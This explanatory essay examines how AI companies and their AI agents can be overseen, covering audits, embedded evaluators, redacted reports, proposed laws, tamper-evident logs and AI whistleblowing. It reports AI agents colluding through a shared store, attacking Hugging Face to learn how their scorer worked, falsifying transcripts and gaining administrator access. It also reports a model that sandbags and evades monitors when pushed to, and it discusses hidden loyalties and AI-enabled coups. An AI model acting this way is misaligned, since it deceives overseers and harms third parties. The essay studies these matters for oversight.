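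An auditor working to today's standard can find mistakes and weak safeguards, but can't promise that the company has shown everything that matters. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they would benefit from a larger market for audits, but they also know first-hand what companies refuse to show.

To test how much difference access makes, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far each auditor could see into a model, how many questions or transcripts it had, and how much computing power it could use. The first task was to measure whether a model treated two groups of people differently. Asking more questions reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A model's decisions contain the information needed to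 compare the groups, so an outsider who can ask many questions could do this job reasonably well.

In the next task, which was closer to the problem of a dishonest agency, the developer secretly gave the auditor the model's response to a different question. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's final decisions scored about 0.5, however many questions it asked. The auditor did better only when it could see more of the calculations that produced those decisions.

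The third task was to detect when a large language model was lying. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no view inside the model scored 0.90, slightly less than one with 100 transcripts and a view of a single internal layer (0.92). Having both raised the score to 0.98. But auditors trained to recognise one kind of lie did much worse on others. With the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

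These results suggest that officials should match an auditor's access to the question, but they don't show how well a real audit would work. The first two tests used small, simple models. In the third, the auditors trained on transcripts that researchers had already labelled as honest or false, and a real auditor would seldom have such labels. The tests also concern only models. To learn why OpenAI waited to tell the Australian government, an auditor would need emails and interviews, because looking inside a model wouldn't reveal the reason.

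### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes giving embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models during training, follow decisions about how the company uses them, and speak directly to staff. Their role resembles an inspector general's more than that of an outside auditor who visits once a year.

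Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The two companies were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced that they would form a joint business group and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

On the day Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that independent evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with AI companies, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. Its staff may still do honest work, but a harsh report could damage a partnership worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation. Anthropic says pooled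 or government money should fund such evaluations in the long term.

In October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people understand these systems well, and many who do have worked with the companies that build them.

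OpenAI started with a smaller trial. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which they could not take off the premises. They still found several new weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

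This is good evidence that outsiders with access can find problems a company's own staff have missed. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will test whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine monitoring and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during one of the company's largest training runs. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

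OpenAI gives each organisation access based on what its task requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Evaluators with a defined task can answer the question they were hired for, but if they can also look around, they might find a problem nobody had thought to ask about, which is how Snider uncovered SHAMROCK.

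### Who decides what evaluators may publish?

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working for two developers at once.

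The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with decide their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve reports from new firms while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve whole reports. It removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

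After the summer trial, OpenAI received a full 61-page report, but the evaluators, METR and Redwood, had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They said they expected more openness in future.

As in Dye's example of the missing receipts, readers of such a summary cannot tell whether a problem was left out or never existed. With a visible redaction, they would at least know that something was missing.

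METR's next major report, in November, concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had seen test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that describing exactly what was speeding up the research would reveal commercial secrets and increase the danger by helping other companies go faster.

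His argument is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to build AI faster could be dangerous in a way that a late farm subsidy is not. But withholding that account also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a given redaction. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as writing that the missing material included some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk". METR's report is still better evidence than a claim from Anthropic alone, because METR saw the data and drew its own conclusions, though readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

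A company can influence a report without removing any of its text. METR and Redwood also sent three researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The researchers agreed on seven questions with OpenAI in advance and could not query the main model involved. According to Reuters, they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

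METR and Redwood praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. They also said they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its caution probably came from wanting to be invited back, which was up to OpenAI.

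### From voluntary reviews to compulsory audits

A legal duty to have audits would weaken an AI company's control over the information its overseers receive, because the company could not respond to a harsh report by refusing the next audit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September 2026, creates no such duty. The one-page, voluntary accord includes independent evaluation among its four measures but doesn't specify who should carry out reviews, what reviewers should see or what they may publish.

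The government has also been secretive about its own reviews of AI models. In August the administration told a few companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government testing, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Some firms that officials had not briefed might stay out of the testing because they didn't know what they would be joining. If the rules stay secret, Congress and the public will find it hard to judge whether the reviews are any good.

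The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026 with support from both parties. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size. It would also set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If those standards replaced a stricter state rule, that state's officials could end up knowing less.

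Under the bill, the government would license competing auditors and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this approach, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supports the audit requirement. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described such federal audit requirements as proposals.

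Illinois law already requires audits. A state that requires them must also decide who chooses the auditor. If companies choose, they can favour auditors who ask fewer questions, even without discussing it with them. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and a body to supervise the auditors. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they examine.

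The next table shows what the main arrangements offer an overseer as of late November 2026.

| Arrangement | What an overseer can learn | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Whatever the company's records show | Usually reports only to the board | Depends on the company |
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly risk summaries, critical incidents and protected complaints | No way to check the summaries | In force |
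| New York's RAISE Act | Names of large developers, quarterly summaries and critical incidents | No way to check the summaries, and no whistleblower protection | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU enforcement powers | Documents and the model itself | Officials must know what to ask for | In force since August 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, records and staff views | The company chooses them and can redact reports | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |
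| White House accord | Whatever companies and evaluators agree | Voluntary, with no rules on access | Signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Findings of licensed auditors, plus incident reports | Depends on Congress passing it | Proposed |

### How far the comparison with intelligence agencies holds

There are good reasons to expect AI companies to be easier to oversee than the CIA. A court or a regulator with the right powers can order them to hand over information even if they call it a trade secret. Millions of people use their products and notice when something goes wrong. Their rivals employ experts who can spot an exaggerated claim, and staff move between companies often enough that few secrets are likely to stay hidden for thirty years, as SHAMROCK did.

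Companies also need money from investors. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a listed company that misleads investors about an important risk can face lawsuits and penalties. That threat should encourage companies to disclose dangers that could hurt their business, though perhaps not dangers that would mostly hurt other people. Congress has no equally direct way to penalize an intelligence agency for a false statement.

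Most of these advantages are weaker for internal deployment. Customers can't complain about a model they have never used, and rivals can't test it. The people who know about it are employees, and many of them hold shares that would lose value in a scandal. An intelligence agency must at least notify Congress before it sets up a compartment. But a company can start using a new model internally without telling anyone outside, unless a law such as SB 53 requires it to include the risks in its next summary.

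Unlike intelligence agencies, AI companies can also often choose who examines them. The CIA's director can't replace the inspector general with a friendlier one, and must explain to Congress any decision to block the inspector general. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can replace them with friendlier ones, and the White House accord doesn't require it to explain why.

As in the earlier audit example, an auditor that leaves out half its findings to be invited back weakens deterrence as much as a company that hides half the evidence.

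## What changes when AI systems do the work and write the records

Evaluators with full access to an AI company will increasingly find that AI systems both did the work and wrote the records of it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that "leads", on Anthropic's scale, means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Governments use these systems too. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the AI research group Forethought, mentions reports that Claude played a part in the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro.

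### Dishonest leaders and unreliable reports

Suppose the intelligence service in the rifles example replaces most of its officers with AI agents. Some agents buy the rifles and track the shipments. Others summarise the results, and one turns the summaries into a briefing for the service's director, who sends it to the president.

If a middleman sells the rifles to someone else, the president could get a false briefing in two ways. The director could find out about the sale and tell the AI agents to leave it out. Or an AI agent that the service had trained to complete deliveries might record the rifles as delivered, and the director, unaware of the sale, would pass this on.

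An honest director who worries about bad reports has good reason to pay for checks on the AI agents. But a dishonest director would control those checks too, so the president needs records or informants that the director can't control. Making AI agents more obedient could reduce unreliable reporting, but it would also help a dishonest director because the agents wouldn't refuse an order to hide something. Forethought similarly argues that "even a perfectly aligned AI" would be catastrophic if it served a leader staging a coup.

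Reports can also become false without anyone intending it, as the NSA's reports to the surveillance court apparently did. If an AI agent notes that nobody has confirmed a delivery, and each later summary has a 90 percent chance of keeping that warning, the warning has a 59 percent chance of surviving five summaries. Human staff lose warnings too, but AI agents make it easy to add layers of summary.

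### The loss of human witnesses

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and other workers, any of whom might refuse to help. They argue that advanced AI could remove this constraint by letting a leader replace these people with systems loyal only to him. A company's chief executive could also have its AI workforce build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models without any other human knowing.

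When AI systems replace human staff, those people are no longer there to refuse orders. Forethought gives the example of several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and says this probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

Employees also alert overseers in less dramatic cases. Fifty analysts complained about intelligence reports at US Central Command, and one intelligence employee reported President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. If AI agents had been doing those jobs, overseers might have heard nothing unless someone had designed the agents to complain.

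In the earlier audit example, misconduct was not worth the risk if the chance of punishment was above 20 percent. Suppose each employee who knows about the misconduct has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, and every report leads to punishment. If 20 employees know, the chance that at least one reports it is 64 percent. If only two know, the chance is just under 10 percent, and misconduct is worth the risk. With these invented figures, misconduct is deterred only if at least five employees know about it.

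Replacing 18 of the 20 employees with 18 copies of one AI model would not restore the original odds. The copies have the same training, so if one of them doesn't report the misconduct, the others probably won't either.

This argument warrants caution. Davidson and colleagues write that the dangers they describe depend on AI much more capable than today's, and they do not estimate how many leaders would try to seize power. Human witnesses are also unreliable, since SHAMROCK lasted thirty years with people running it. A director who orders an AI agent to hide something usually has to put the order in writing, whereas Richard Bissell could hint at an assassination plot in conversation with Allen Dulles and leave no record of what either man understood.

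But a written order helps only if someone keeps it. Forethought notes that government contracts often require AI companies to retain no data. Under such a contract, the company can't check how the agency used its model, and only the agency can keep the record.

### More activity than people can read

In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic says an automated monitor checks all their actions before they happen. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Reviewing each decision for one minute would have taken about 100,000 full-time staff.

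A separate automated system afterwards searches for problems in transcripts, the records of what AI agents read, wrote and did. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person, or one in every 2,000 flagged. Anthropic's staff therefore depend on automated systems to identify which problems deserve attention.

The low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the AI agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. Zegart's counts of congressional hearings were hard to interpret for much the same reason. Anthropic could learn more by planting actions it knows to be harmful. If the monitor blocked 90 of 100 planted actions, and real misconduct were equally easy to detect, the monitor would have missed about 2,400 harmful actions in August. If real misconduct were better hidden than the planted actions, that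 estimate would be too low.

Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads, based on internal records that included the company's Slack messages. If the models tend to overstate Claude's contribution, the published figure will be too high, and repeating the exercise with the same models won't reveal the error. People, such as embedded evaluators with employee-like access, could check the figure by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing the models' answers.

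Human review takes time, and a company in a race with its rivals will be tempted to do less of it. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

OpenAI announced in September that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI systems, and released six, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Such reports are useful, but they can cover only behaviour the company has noticed.

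### Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor

Many models write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they act. Reading them can reveal a model's plans in a way that reading an official's finished memorandum usually can't. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described the method as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its notes and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. It could also sometimes evade the monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

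These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do more than what it normally does. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking notes, and found it less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

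That last result is ambiguous, because a model will receive fewer flags if it behaves better or if its misbehaviour is harder to detect. If the flags depended partly on reading the notes, some of the improvement might reflect Astra's greater control over those notes. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers of the model repeatedly. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A company that alone kept its models readable might lose ground to its rivals.

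A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A company that relied only on tests could then honestly report that its AI agents follow the rules, even though they break them during ordinary work. Comparing test results with records of real work would help if the monitors could understand those records.

### Why AI systems could be easier to check than people

The opposing argument is that AI agents leave better evidence than officials ever have. Forethought writes that AI agents "think out loud" and automatically create records, which other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. CIA officers at the COBALT prison kept almost no detailed records of their interrogations, whereas an AI agent's actions normally pass through software that can record them all.

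Reading the records also takes much less time. Senate staff spent about three years on six million pages of CIA documents. An investigator with enough computing power can have AI systems search a similar amount in days, although a fast search doesn't guarantee a reliable answer.

The most unusual advantage is that investigators can rerun an AI agent, which they can't do with a human official. Paper records rarely show why an official gave a false account. If an agent wrote a false report, investigators could restore the situation in which it did so and repeat it a hundred times, then change one fact and repeat it a hundred more. Suppose the agent wrote the false report in 40 runs when the reader was an overseer, but only 5 when the reader was an engineer. That would be good evidence that the audience affected the answer.

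To repeat a situation the model faced, investigators need the same model and an accurate record of what it saw. They also need the repeat to be realistic enough that the model doesn't treat it as a test. A dishonest leader could deny them all three, so the method is most useful to a leader who wants to know the truth or an overseer with the power to demand access.

### What METR could learn about the Hugging Face attack

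METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best available test of these arguments. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some used a shared software store as a message board.

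About 1,200 AI agents joined the board between 8 and 13 July 2026 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR's researchers received the messages and the transcripts in stages.

| Visit to OpenAI | Transcripts METR had | Message-board records | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | A partial set, then the full set late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
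| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The full set | The main kinds of message, but the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The full set | A detailed history, with transcripts covering just over 90 percent of the board's activity |

The researchers found the gap by picking messages at random and looking for the transcript of the AI agent that had written each one. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and estimated the early transcripts' coverage at roughly 30 percent. With the final set of transcripts, METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author.

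METR could estimate how much was missing because the message board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. This is an improvement on Michael Horowitz's audit of FBI applications, which could not reliably detect omissions. However, OpenAI supplied both the message board and the transcripts, so comparing them would offer weaker protection against a company that altered both consistently.

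METR concluded that the AI agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the required data without solving their tasks. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data.

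Many AI agents wrote in their notes that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" to explain why it continued. Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so. Some of these agents noted that reporting was not their job or that they had nobody to tell.

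More than a thousand potential witnesses raised no alarm. This supports the concern about replacing employees with AI, though it is only one incident. Most of the AI agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and they were working on tasks that rewarded breaking into software. They also left notes that explained their conduct more openly than most officials' memos do.

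### What METR could not verify

METR could not realistically read the transcripts itself, because many were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged two million tokens, the full set would fill about five million pages, nearly as many as the Senate staff read. METR instead assigned most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

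These AI agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people could not have completed a similar investigation in six days.

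GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5 percent of the AI agents. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no evidence that Sol had misled the researchers on purpose, but could not rule it out.

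AI agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. All the examples METR found were small and obvious experiments, and the agents' notes suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR found no sign of more extensive tampering but acknowledged that successful tampering might leave none. AI agents had also gained administrator access to the system holding the message board before OpenAI copied it, so METR could not rule out later changes there.

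METR could not re-run the main model because OpenAI, by its own account, had deactivated it after the attack and closed it even to its own researchers. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it removed one of the main advantages of investigating AI, which is being able to run the same system again.

Readers of the published report could check less than METR could. METR gave OpenAI more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the AI agents' notes, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30, and METR had to paraphrase others. The agreed questions excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

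### Logs that leaders can't quietly change

Forethought proposes that the US government keep comprehensive logs of its use of AI and treat them as federal records, so that officials would have a legal duty to preserve them. Making the logs tamper-evident would also make later changes visible.

Software can calculate a short code, or fingerprint, from any record, and changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint. In a tamper-evident log, the software calculates each new fingerprint from the latest entry and the previous fingerprint. The organisation regularly sends the newest fingerprint to an outside body, for example every hour. If someone later rewrites an old entry, the fingerprints from that entry onward change and no longer match the outside copies.

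The outside body can hold the fingerprints without seeing the records, so an intelligence service could protect its sources and a company could protect its trade secrets. The fingerprints would also help with the problem in Dye's model, where an agency can stay silent and pretend that receipts never existed. An overseer with the fingerprint of a missing record would know that the record had existed, and could penalise the agency for losing it.

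However, if an AI agent falsified an entry before the software calculated its fingerprint, the log would preserve the falsehood. To prevent that, the organisation would have to record actions with software that the AI agents couldn't reach. The log would also miss anything that happened outside it, such as a spoken order or a message on another service. METR found that some AI agents had communicated outside the main board.

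Keeping full copies outside the organisation would protect them from destruction but give spies and thieves another place to attack. Records of AI work can also include private information about customers or citizens. A reasonable compromise might be to deposit the fingerprints widely and keep full copies of only the most sensitive work, under the control of a court or an inspector general.

Leaders may resist even this, since a president who benefits from plausible deniability would have little reason to want a permanent record of his instructions. Logs also don't help if overseers choose not to read them. Forethought therefore suggests having software automatically send suspicious cases to a court or a congressional committee. Members could still ignore the warnings, but they could no longer truthfully deny having been told.

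### AI systems as auditors

METR's experience suggests that auditors of large AI operations will have to use AI, and that the AI's mistakes will affect their findings. One obvious improvement is to use a different model from the one they are auditing. If two AI auditors each miss 10 percent of serious problems and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same problem only 1 percent of the time. Two copies of one model might both miss the same 10 percent.

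Different companies' models may still share weaknesses, because developers often use similar data and methods. A company also won't want to send its secrets to a competitor so that the competitor's model can check its systems. Auditors could run the competitor's model on isolated computers, or use a model that anyone can download, though a downloadable model might be less capable than the systems it has to check.

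People can test an AI auditor by rereading a random sample of the decisions it approved. If they check 300 and find no problems, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the approved decisions are bad. This works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. To rule out, with the same confidence, a problem that occurs once in 47,000 decisions, they would have to check about 141,000.

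Davidson and colleagues also want auditors to examine the models, their training data and their training code for signs of hidden loyalty to a leader. They acknowledge that such loyalties could be very difficult to detect, especially if the developer has much better technology than its overseers. Auditors would face Weber's problem again, with the developer's AI systems in place of the trained officials.

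### AI systems that report misconduct

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that an AI system should sometimes have a duty to report serious wrongdoing by the organisation that makes or runs it. They want it to follow a fixed route instead of emailing journalists or officials on its own initiative. It would normally report to the organisation's compliance office first. If the office failed to act, the report would go to an independent auditor and then to a regulator. In an urgent case, the system could go straight to the auditor or the regulator.

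Before accepting a report, investigators would check whether the system had proper access to the information and whether its claim matched the logs. They would replace its name with a pseudonym. If it disclosed secrets through any other channel, the organisation could treat that as a breach of confidentiality.

Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of websites that ask users for permission to collect their data. Studies have found that some sites collect data without consent. A reporting system could detect this and notify the company, then alert an auditor if the company did nothing.

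Their proposal would give AI agents somewhere to report. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident noted that they had no such place, but almost none of the agents considered reporting at all, so a reporting channel without suitable training would probably have changed little.

False reports are a serious objection to having AI agents report to investigators. If agents made a billion decisions a month, as Anthropic's did, and wrongly reported one in a million, investigators would receive 1,000 false reports a month, about five times the number of hotline contacts Christopher Fox's office received in the same period. Investigators would need more AI to sort the reports, and that AI might discard the genuine ones.

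An AI system's report would also carry less weight than an officer's, because the system has no career to risk. Its report is valuable mainly if it includes evidence that someone else can check.

Slavkovik and colleagues also acknowledge that criminals might exploit a reporting channel to steal secrets, and that rivals might trick a system into making false accusations. They add that the law doesn't yet settle who is liable for a wrongful report, or whether an engineer who builds a reporting system is protected as a whistleblower. They treat reports about users separately, because a device that can inform on people in their own homes threatens their privacy.

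Companies also have little reason to build a system that might report them, and a dishonest leader could train it not to. Legislators could make a reporting channel a condition of government contracts, but someone outside the organisation would have to test that it worked.

As a different safeguard, Forethought suggests training government AI systems to follow the law and not just their instructions. Such a system could refuse an illegal order even if it had no way to report it. But it would need to know what the law allows, and in secret work the agency may influence the official legal advice, as the CIA did with waterboarding. An AI system trained to accept that advice would have had no grounds to refuse to assist.
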